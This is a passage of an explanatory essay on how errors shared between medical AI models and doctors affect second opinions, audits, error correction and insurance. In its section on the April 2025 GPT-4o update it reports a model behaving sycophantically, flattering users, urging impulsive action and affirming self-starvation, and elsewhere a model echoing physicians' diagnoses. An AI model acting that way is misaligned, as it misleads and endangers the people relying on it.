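If *q* is 5% and ρ is 0.25%, the chance that all three models fail the person is at most 0.3%. But training this stable takes a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues consider splitting the data more practical. Neither method helps if the data contain no information about the person's condition. Companies that train on much the same internet text would need separate sources of information to avoid sharing gaps of that kind.

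Sometimes it is easier to give one model the missing information than to consult a second model. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on questions about Australian clinical rules, such as who qualifies for a funded vaccine. Each model answered each question once from memory and once with the text of the rule. In 791 cases a model got at least one of the two answers wrong, and in 684 of these it was wrong only without the rule. On a few questions about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients, models that answered wrongly had used an outdated rule, a foreign one or the one that applies to most Australians. A second model that had learned the same outdated rule would have been little help.

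This remedy works when somebody knows which document the model needs, but it is easy to supply the wrong one. Epstein, a general practitioner who wrote the answer key, later had to correct an answer that didn't match the current guideline.

Researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet propose showing clinicians the disagreement among many models instead of combining the answers. The clinician would normally see the models' most common diagnosis and a measure of uncertainty, and could open the minority opinions if the case seemed to need them. In a demonstration with more than 30 models, described in the institute's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), the share of models that agreed ranged from about 48% on complex cases to over 90% on well-established diagnoses. In one case, a model trained on data from the Eastern Mediterranean suggested a genetic condition that all the others had missed.

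The demonstration used invented cases, and nobody has yet tested whether the system helps clinicians treat patients. A lone dissenting answer will often be wrong. If each of 30 models independently gave an odd answer in 5% of cases, 79% of cases would have at least one such answer, and a busy clinician couldn't investigate them all. Farhad Abtahi, one of the researchers behind the proposal, argues that agreement among independent models is real evidence, but when all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

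## Whether a second opinion still catches the mistake

Suppose each doctor misses 30% of some hard-to-spot emergency, such as severe asthma in patients who play down their symptoms. If two doctors err independently, both will miss it in 9% of patients (0.3 × 0.3). If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will miss it in 15.3%. A model with fixed blind spots misses the same share of patients however often they ask, so it does better than two doctors only if it misses fewer than 9% of these emergencies, or fewer than 15.3% if the doctors' errors are correlated. A model that misses 20% would catch more emergencies than one doctor but fewer than two.

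This comparison assumes that patients ask again before they become dangerously ill, but a patient whose doctor has reassured them may not. If only half of patients see a second doctor and the doctors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 23% never get the right advice, so the model that misses 20% does better.

The comparison also assumes that the model would repeat every miss on a second run, which is probably too harsh. When the medical chatbot Doctorina diagnosed the same simulated patients twice, the correlation between its errors in the two runs was about 0.52, not 1. With the same correlation on emergencies, a model run twice could miss about 15% of them on each run and still match two doctors whose errors are independent. It could miss about 24% on each run and match two doctors whose errors have a correlation of 0.3.

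Asking twice also leads to more false alarms if patients go to hospital whenever either adviser tells them to. If each doctor wrongly sends 10% of people with harmless symptoms to hospital, two independent doctors will send 19% between them.

Patients can also ask one model and one doctor. If the model misses 20% of emergencies, the doctor misses 30%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they will miss the same 11.5% of emergencies. That is better than the 15.3% for two doctors, but this assumes that the doctor's errors are no more correlated with the model's than with another doctor's.

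### Doctors and models working separately

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, tested such mixtures on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, the online platform that Barnett and colleagues used. They took 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians and had five AI models diagnose the same cases. They then simulated groups of physicians, groups of models and mixed groups.

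Groups that mixed physicians and AI models were the most accurate, across medical specialties and levels of experience. Groups of models alone did better than 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, according to Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, but adding physicians still helped. When the models failed, a physician often knew the right diagnosis. The researchers attributed the gain to humans and models making different kinds of errors. Amoei and colleagues note that in this study a model's errors differed more from a physician's than from another model's.

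Pooling answers from several models can help even without humans. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), single models included the right diagnosis in their top five 59.0% of the time on average, and three models together did so 75.3% of the time. But Zöller and colleagues' mixed groups of humans and models beat groups of models, so pooling alone doesn't explain their result.

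The models in both studies are now old, and as models improve, the cases they still get wrong may increasingly be ones that doctors get wrong too. In the primary-care study of Doctorina and four newer models, physicians missed nearly all of the cases that every system missed. Zöller and colleagues used written cases instead of real patients and looked only at diagnosis, not treatment.

Neither the physicians nor the models in the study had access to the other group's answers. In practice, the second adviser often knows what the first one said.

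### When the doctor sees the model's answer

A doctor who reads a model's advice may correct a mistake or pick one up. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) measures both. Its *correction rate* is the share of initially wrong diagnoses that physicians put right after seeing the advice, and its *misleading rate* is the share of initially correct diagnoses that they wrongly gave up. If doctors are wrong at rate *e* before they see the advice, then

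error rate after the advice = *e*(1 − correction rate) + (1 − *e*)(misleading rate)

Suppose the correction rate is 50% and the misleading rate is 10%. Doctors who start with an error rate of 30% improve to 22%, but doctors who start at 2% worsen to 10.8%. To benefit, the second group would need a misleading rate of about 1% or less. That is possible if the model is rarely wrong on those cases, because doctors can't adopt a mistake the model doesn't make.

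*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested how bad AI advice affects physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In 2025 the researchers gave six written cases to each of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. The physicians could choose whether to look at recommendations from GPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. The researchers offered half of the physicians sound recommendations for all six cases, and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six.

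*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these cases. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day, and a blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disorder. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that the physicians had never received.

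Physicians who got bad advice on three of the six cases scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who got only good advice, and their first-choice diagnosis was right 18.3 percentage points less often. Because the comparison group didn't work alone, some of the loss may come from missing out on useful help. But the averages also include the three cases where both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the losses on the other three were about twice as large.

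A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac also describes, did compare clinicians with their own unaided performance. The 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help.

The largest effect comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy among inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7%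 to 19.8%.

Since 30% of those 40 suggestions were wrong, the radiologist and the supposed AI were both wrong on about 16% of the mammograms for very experienced radiologists and about 24% for the others. If the radiologists had made errors no more often when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right, these figures would have been only 5% and 6%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists on the other mammograms.

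Clinicians may also miss false statements in a model's output. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the statements GPT-4o had made up, and did no better when the stakes were higher. Experience seems to help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which experienced doctors resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did.

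Doctors sometimes make the opposite mistake and give a good model too little weight. A second opinion only helps if the doctor can tell when to follow it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar that described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one measure of accuracy, the model did better than 78% of them, but on average they did no better when they could see its output.

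### When the model sees the doctor's answer

A doctor can also sway a model, as Lopez and colleagues found when they gave models misleading lists from clinicians. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in transcripts from a trial with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Some physicians consulted the model before answering. Others wrote down their own diagnoses first and pasted them in with the case, and the model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them.

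The model didn't seem to follow those instructions. In a sample of 58 cases, half from each group, its answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% when it answered first. Repeating the diagnoses isn't necessarily a mistake, because some of them were right and the model's list of five left room for its own ideas. But a physician could easily take the overlap as independent confirmation.

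The physicians still benefited from the model's second opinion, even though their own answers had influenced it. They scored 75% with ordinary resources and 82% after consulting the model. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% overall, which wasn't significantly different from 82%. The model alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it was often a good idea.

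Patients can influence a model in the same way. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* found that six models became much less accurate when simulated patients pushed an explanation they already favoured. An asthma patient who tells a chatbot that the doctor thinks it's only anxiety may therefore get a worse second opinion than one who just describes the symptoms.

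### How much of the overlap comes from copying

Doctors and models sometimes agree on a wrong diagnosis even when neither has seen the other's answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions the researchers had chosen to be difficult. An assistant running on GPT-4o suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see the suggestions in only 140 of them.

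When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). Doctors who couldn't see it did so in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The difference isn't statistically significant, and after adjustment the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall in agreement with the wrong suggestion to a rise of about 37 percentage points.

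So perhaps 70% of the agreement on wrong answers would have happened even if the doctor hadn't seen the model's answer, because both would have made the same plausible mistake. The cases were unusually hard, however, so such agreement may be rarer in ordinary practice.

Overall, doctors using the assistant had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The gain came from the harder cases. On the easiest quarter, doctors did 7.7 percentage points worse with the assistant. We would expect this from the formula for correction and misleading rates, since doctors who rarely make mistakes have little to gain from advice and more to lose. But the researchers treat the comparison by difficulty as exploratory, and the paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its affiliations.

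AI help can make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants who diagnosed cancer cases without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. A majority vote among them was right 70.5% of the time, but would have reached 75.6% if their errors had been independent. Participants who had AI help during the task were more accurate, and a score for how often they made the same errors was 25.7, compared with 47.1 without AI. The AI probably corrected mistakes that many of them would otherwise have made. A widely used tool can therefore remove some shared errors while adding its own.

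Some evidence from real clinics also suggests that doctors don't simply copy a model. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but notes that look alike on average could still contain a few copied errors.

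### When both doctors use the same tool

A patient who sees two doctors may get the same AI model's opinion from both. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research on about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions. The tool's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026.

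According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 556,200 of these clinicians were physicians. The share of questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% to 88% by specialty and was highest in emergency medicine. Clinicians are probably worse at spotting a wrong answer on subjects they know less well.

Suppose doctors working alone each miss 30% of the cases of some emergency, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that the tool always misses the same 20% of cases, unrelated to the ones doctors find hard, and that some doctors use the tool and always accept its answer.

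| Share of doctors who follow the tool | Misses by one doctor | Misses by two doctors in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 9% |
| A quarter | 27.5% | 8.6% |
| Half | 25% | 10.3% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

Every doctor who follows the tool makes fewer mistakes. Patients who see two doctors benefit when a few doctors follow it, because a doctor who follows the tool and one who doesn't will miss different cases. But if more than about 35% of doctors follow it, these patients are worse off than if nobody used it, because they lose an independent second judgment. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring, too, each adviser can become more accurate while overall results get worse, but here it happens without competition.

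Doctors don't accept everything a tool tells them, so the real effect is likely smaller. Only 13.9% of the questions to OpenEvidence were about diagnosis. The study didn't check whether the answers were right or whether clinicians followed them. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

### Getting two separate judgments

Seugling's *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (2026) summarises a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* as arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up rather than cancel out. This is probably the review by W. Michael Brode that Bihorac describes. Brode recommends that clinicians form their own view of a case before consulting AI, and asks developers to build this step into their software.

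Forming a view first doesn't guarantee a better decision. In another experiment that Bihorac cites, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds with help from an AI that gradually became less reliable. Recording their own judgment first didn't improve their overall accuracy. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who saw the model's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. A physician who has already answered can still give up a correct diagnosis, and a model that reads the physician's answer may repeat it.

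It is better for the doctor and the model each to answer before seeing the other's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments is more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. In one of the experiments it reanalyses, 21 endoscopists classified 504 bowel lesions from video clips, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it.

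Some evidence counts against keeping the two opinions strictly separate. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a review of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. The combined teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

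A clinician and a model that answer separately will sometimes disagree. Amoei and colleagues would then send the case to a second clinician who judges it independently, since always siding with the first clinician or the model would waste the other's opinion. This could be expensive. In their example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong on 80 and the model alone on 60, so at least one case in seven would need another clinician.

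### Auditing a clinician and a model

Before a hospital pays for a model to give second opinions, it needs to know how often its clinicians and the model are wrong about the same patients. In Amoei and colleagues' audit, clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then gives the same information to a fixed version of the model, marks both answers against a reference standard, and sorts the cases by whether both were right, only one was wrong or both were wrong.

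Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the clinicians' mistakes a model would catch. Two models could each be right 90% of the time, but one might fail on the same cases as the clinicians while the other catches most of their mistakes.

In the example, the clinician is wrong on 95 cases and the model on 75. Both are wrong on 15 of the same cases, about twice the seven or so expected if their errors were independent. The model is still right on 80 of the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong (84%), compared with about 88 if errors were independent. The overlap makes the second opinion less useful, but the model could still catch most of the clinician's mistakes.

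The first round of the audit measures only what the model could catch, so Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat it with clinicians using the model, to see whether they accept its corrections. They also want a stricter limit on shared errors in cases where a mistake could cause serious harm.

The audit needs far more cases than most hospitals could easily check. Under the suggested limit of 1.2 times the independent rate, the whole margin of error for the shared-error rate must fall below about 0.86% of cases. An audit of 1,000 cases meets this limit only if it finds two shared errors or fewer, but a pair with independent errors would make about seven on average, so it would pass only 3% of the time. With 20,000 cases, the audit would allow up to about 145 shared errors, an independent pair would be expected to make about 142, and it would pass 60% of the time. For an independent pair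 to pass 90% of the time, the audit would need roughly 40,000 cases, each with a reliable correct answer.

A hospital would need fewer cases to test a looser limit. If it only wanted to know whether the model catches at least three-quarters of its clinicians' errors, the 95 errors in the example would be just enough, because the margin of error around 84% runs from about 76% to 90%. This wouldn't show that the errors are independent, but the hospital may not need to know that to decide whether a second opinion is worth having.

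Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit for a language model and clinicians working without it. A hospital that completed one would have to repeat it after every major update to the model.

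## How a repeated error is found, corrected and paid for

Mullainathan's argument that biased algorithms are easier to correct than biased people is about errors that somebody has already found. With medical advice, finding the error can take much longer than fixing it. Until it is fixed, every patient with the affected condition gets the same bad advice, and if thousands of them are harmed, it isn't clear who would pay.

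### Noticing the error

A repeated error leaves a clear pattern in pooled records. Suppose again that 10,000 asthma patients a year ask one model for advice, and all get the same bad advice to wait rather than go to hospital immediately. If 5% of such patients come to serious harm when they wait and 1% when they go immediately, about ten in every 200 would be seriously harmed instead of two. About 190 patients would ask each week, so anyone who knew all the outcomes could spot the problem in little more than a week. If the same patients went to 1,000 doctors, each doctor would see about ten a year, too few to notice anything.

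Patients can't see this pattern because each knows only their own case. The developer may not see it either, because it has the advice in its chat logs but a hospital has the record of what happened next. If the developer learned the outcome for only one patient in a hundred, it would take two years to collect 200 outcomes.

The developer would also miss the pattern by looking only at totals. Suppose the model gives a million consultations a year, and 1% of patients of every other type are also harmed. In a typical month, the asthma error would add about 33 cases to an expected 833, and monthly totals often vary that much by chance.

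The developer could instead sort consultations by type of case and track the outcomes for each type. Suppose there are 100 equally common types, and the developer investigates whenever seven or more of 200 patients of one type come to harm. If it knew every outcome, it would have an 88% chance of catching the asthma error in the first 200 patients, but it would also have about 20 false alarms a year. Somebody also has to choose the types. If the model fails only asthma patients who play down their symptoms, and the developer groups them with all other asthma patients, the harm rate for the whole group may rise too little to notice.

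Doctors who see the patients later can also report an error, but only if they disagree with the model's advice. If a model had been trained in the 1980s on what doctors then believed about the heart drugs encainide and flecainide, it would have recommended them, and many doctors would have agreed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave a faulty update to nearly all ChatGPT users and withdrew it within days. The company began releasing the update, a new version of ChatGPT's then-default model GPT-4o, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

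Some of the replies could have damaged people's health. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, which it provided.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that paying users would get it later on Tuesday 29 April. The episode lasted about five days.

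Bad medical advice could easily take longer to find than ChatGPT's flattery did. People could recognise the flattery just by reading it, and it turned up in conversations on many subjects, so complaints accumulated quickly. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the problem before the withdrawal. An asthma patient can't tell by reading "wait until morning" that the advice is wrong.

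A blind spot shared by every earlier version of a model could also take longer to fix. OpenAI already had a version of GPT-4o without the new fault, so it could go back to that one. With no such version, the developer would have to change the model or its instructions, then check that the change hadn't caused other errors.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

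The cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Ratings could mislead the developer of a medical adviser in the same way. A patient who is told that a symptom is harmless may feel relieved and give the answer a thumbs-up, long before learning that it was wrong. Because ratings are the easiest feedback to collect, the developer could mistake under-triage for good advice.

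### How quickly professionals change

Once a developer has a working fix, it can reach every user within a day or so. Correcting a mistake among doctors is slower because each one has to hear about it and change their habits, but it is hard to say how much slower.

Clinicians can adopt a new tool quickly when it seems useful, as they did with OpenEvidence. Giving up a mistaken belief may take longer, as it did for the Canadian financial advisers with their expensive funds. Neither case shows how long doctors take to drop a treatment after a trial finds it harmful.

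Even when doctors correct a mistake fairly quickly, many patients get bad advice. If the number of doctors making the mistake halves every year, the total number of bad consultations is the same as if they had all kept making it for about 17 months and then stopped together.

One advantage of slow change is that new mistakes also spread slowly. If a few doctors adopt a bad treatment, others can learn from what happens to those doctors' patients. This protection isn't reliable, as the heart drugs showed, but when a model update reaches everyone in two days, nobody has time to learn from the first users.

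### Common errors and rare ones

If a model always gets a certain type of case wrong, then

number of patients misadvised = consultations per day × share of consultations with that type of case × days until the error is corrected

Suppose a model gives a million consultations a day, a modest number given that ChatGPT alone gets at least 40 million health questions a day. Suppose also that the developer learns the outcome for one patient in ten, needs the outcomes of 200 affected patients to detect an error, and then takes five days to fix it. For simplicity, assume the harm appears immediately.

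| | Common case (1 in 1,000) | Rare case (1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients misadvised per day | 1,000 | 10 |
| Days to detect the error | 2 | 200 |
| Days to fix it | 5 | 5 |
| Total patients misadvised | 7,000 | 2,050 |

Whether the condition is common or rare, 2,000 patients get bad advice before the developer detects the error, though detection takes longer for the rare condition. The totals differ because, during the five days of repair, another 5,000 patients with the common condition get bad advice, but only 50 with the rare one.

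Developers therefore need different remedies for the two kinds of error. Fixing errors twice as fast would spare 2,500 patients with the common condition and 25 with the rare one. Learning the outcomes of twice as many patients would spare 1,000 in each group.

Suppose doctors advised the same patients and didn't improve. If they got the common case wrong 5% of the time, they would misadvise 50 patients a day and reach the model's total of 7,000 after 140 days. If they got the rare case wrong 30% of the time, they would reach the model's total of 2,050 after nearly two years. After those points, the model would have misadvised fewer patients than the doctors, provided its error didn't return.

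New updates can undo this advantage. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. If a medical model were updated that often, and each update introduced a new error on an equally common type of case that lasted seven days, the model would give 1,000 patients a day the wrong advice for a tenth of the time. That averages 100 patients a day, twice the doctors' 50.

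### Releasing updates gradually

A developer can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a small share of users first. In the example above, suppose an update introduces the common error and the developer releases it to 10% of users. The model then gives bad advice to 100 patients a day. Detection takes 20 days instead of two, so 2,000 patients still get bad advice before then, but only 500 more get it during the repair. The total falls from 7,000 to 2,500.

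Gradual release hardly helps with the rare error. With only one affected patient a day, the developer would need more than five years to detect it, and would have released the update to everyone long before then. Testing rare cases on purpose works better. Researchers did this with their asthma scenarios for ChatGPT Health, and found a dangerous answer without waiting for a patient to be harmed. But a tester has to think of the case and know the right answer, so this method can miss errors that the medical profession shares.

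Gradual release also depends on measuring the right thing. OpenAI tried the sycophantic update on a small group first, but looked at measures such as ratings and usage, which gave little sign of the problem. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when such measures looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers may notice an odd tone, but they are unlikely to include enough patients with early respiratory failure to reveal that a model misses the condition.

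### Why insurers prefer independent errors

Malpractice insurance works well for independent errors because the number of claims is predictable. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 doctors, and each has a 2% chance of a $500,000 claim in any year. The insurer can expect about 200 claims a year, costing $100 million in total. The actual number of claims will usually be within about 14 of 200, so an insurer with enough money for 250 would almost never run short.

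Now suppose 10,000 clinics rely on one model, which has a 2% chance each year of a fault that leads to a claim against every clinic. The expected number of claims is still 200 a year. But in 49 years out of 50 there are no claims, and in the other year there are 10,000, which cost $5 billion. At $100 million a year, premiums would take 50 years to cover that, and the fault could appear in the first year. Covering more clinics that use the same model only increases the loss when the fault occurs.

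The insurer could spread its risk over clinics that use different models, but few companies make the most capable models, and even different models share some errors. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, has warned that reliance on a few model providers could cause correlated losses. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, normally pool the risks of many insurers, but pooling doesn't work if all those insurers have customers who depend on the same model. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares such losses to those from terrorism or a pandemic.

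Many doctors can also make the same mistake, but malpractice insurers may not have to pay for it. Courts usually compare a doctor with competent colleagues, so a patient may have no claim if most of those colleagues would have done the same. Malpractice claims may therefore make doctors' errors look more independent than they are.

### The warnings of November 2026

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on these risks on 23 November 2026. Its main finding, according to the university's *AI Resilience* (2026), is that AI systems that seem independent can share underlying weaknesses, so failures could spread across whole industries.

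According to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), the report distinguishes two ways AI systems could fail together. *Concentration* means that many companies depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. *Correlation* means that separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data or design, even if nothing has broken down. A company can reduce concentration by buying from a second supplier, but two medical chatbots from different suppliers might still tell the same asthma patient to wait.

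The report also sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. Ordinary insurance can in principle cover limited losses with clear causes. At the other extreme, the size and cause of losses are almost impossible to determine in advance. An asthma error in one popular model would probably fall in between, since investigators could identify the cause but thousands of patients might have claims. The report suggests that governments and insurers may have to share the cost of especially large losses, as they do in some countries after natural disasters or terrorist attacks.

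The report's evidence is limited. It comes from 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the report doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The report's example of a widespread failure is the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million computers in 2024, which did not directly involve AI.

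Aon, a corporate insurance broker and risk adviser, gave a similar warning that month about failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Aon's Kevin Kalinich had earlier told Reinsurance News that traditional insurance relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools", though he was talking about AI causing job losses and market turmoil, not about bad advice.

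Zurich and Aon both have a commercial interest in warning about AI, because warnings can help to justify higher premiums, sell risk advice or persuade governments to cover the worst losses. The arithmetic of correlated claims is sound regardless, but this interest makes the warnings weak evidence that a large failure is likely.

### Who would pay

Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI-related damage. CSIS cites a report in The Information that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude it from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Approval lets an insurer add an exclusion, but some customers may still be covered.

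Insurers' AI exclusions may not yet apply to medical advice. The Intelligence Council (2026), in *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve*, says standard wording available since 1 January 2026 lets insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, but doctors' malpractice insurance is a separate product. Regulation Tomorrow lists professional indemnity, the broader type of insurance that covers bad professional advice, among the policies that often don't mention AI. CSIS says most people in the industry read such policies as covering AI, but Regulation Tomorrow expects disputes over claims.

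Not all insurers want to exclude AI. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their cyber insurance applied to AI. Some specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover, but according to CSIS it is limited to $25 million to $50 million per customer. That would be plenty for one clinic's claims, but far too little for a developer facing all 10,000.

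CSIS also says that OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, or 6% of the $5 billion in the example. Large developers could pay some claims themselves, but their contracts often limit what they owe business customers. This leaves more of the cost with clinics and, if the clinics can't pay, with patients. A patient who asks a chatbot directly has no clinic to make a claim against.

CSIS proposes that the US government prepare to cover part of the most extreme losses, as it does for nuclear accidents. CSIS emphasizes a national database of AI incidents more, based on the system that pilots and others use to report aviation safety problems. Insurers currently can't tell which AI models their customers use or how often those models cause losses, so they can't set sensible prices.

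Such a database could also help developers find repeated errors. Staff at one hospital might see a single asthma patient who waited too long on a chatbot's advice and not consider it important, but the database could collect 200 similar reports from different hospitals. For this to work, staff would have to ask patients whether they had consulted a chatbot, and record which model it was and what it advised.

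## Which calibration and referral failures matter most

Nobody can test a medical model on every kind of patient, so developers and hospitals have to decide which failures to look for first. A model's average calibration doesn't help them much with that choice, because it can look perfect while some patients always get bad advice.

### How average calibration hides a blind spot

Suppose two advisers answer questions about 100 equally common types of case, and each always claims to be 95% sure. The first is wrong 5% of the time on every type. The second is always right on 95 types and always wrong on the other five. Both are right 95% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated on average.

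The first adviser's "95% sure" is accurate for every type of patient, while the second adviser's is accurate for none. Patients of the five types the second adviser gets wrong receive advice that sounds as reliable as everyone else's. If it were calibrated on each type separately, it would express almost no confidence in its answers for those five types, and the patients would know to ask someone else.

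Testers therefore have to check calibration by type of case. If an adviser is always wrong on a type, very few cases are needed to detect it. The first adviser would get three out of three cases of one type wrong only about once in 8,000 attempts, so three such errors strongly suggest a blind spot. If an adviser is wrong half the time on some types, a tester could try ten cases of each type and investigate any type with three or more errors. This would catch about 95% of the weak types and wrongly flag about 1% of the sound ones.

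The hard part of testing rare types of consultation is finding cases. If a type makes up one consultation in 100,000, a tester would have to go through 300,000 random consultations, on average, to find three, so testers usually have to write rare cases themselves.

### What a referral threshold does

An adviser's referral threshold should depend on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a needless referral. Suppose a missed emergency is *R* times as bad, and a patient's risk of having one is *p*. The expected harm is *pR* if the adviser doesn't refer the patient and 1 − *p* if it does. These are equal when

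*p* = 1/(1 + *R*)

so the adviser should refer anyone whose risk is higher than that. If a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is 1%. If it is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) explains how to estimate *R* for a model without seeing inside it. A tester asks the model for a risk estimate and a recommendation on many cases, then looks for the value of *R* that best explains the recommendations. A model that starts referring patients at a risk of 20% behaves as though a missed emergency were only four times as bad as a needless referral.

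No single referral threshold suits every health system. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test based on primary care in Nigeria, scores models under three sets of penalties. One penalizes missed emergencies very heavily and needless referrals lightly, while another penalizes needless referrals heavily because the hospitals are nearly full.

Doctors' thresholds vary, so a patient turned away by one doctor may get a referral from the next, whereas a model applies much the same threshold to everyone. Suppose that in 10 million consultations, 100,000 patients have vague symptoms that carry a 2% risk of an emergency, so 2,000 of them are having one. Suppose also that half of doctors refer patients whose risk is above 1%, and the other half refer only those above 3%. At the first visit, doctors would send home 1,000 of the 2,000. If those 1,000 all saw a second doctor in time, 500 would still go without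 a referral. A model with a 3% threshold would send all 2,000 home, however often they asked.

With a 1% threshold, the model would refer all 2,000 patients with an emergency, which is more than two doctors would refer. But it would also refer the 98,000 patients who have the same symptoms and no emergency. Those extra visits equal almost 1% of the 10 million consultations. In this example, they are worthwhile if a missed emergency is more than 49 times as bad as a needless referral.

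Extra visits don't always catch more emergencies. If an update only made the model quicker to send people to hospital, hospitals could get the 100,000 visits without finding any more emergencies. The model could fill many waiting rooms in the same week, whereas a single overcautious doctor would fill only one.

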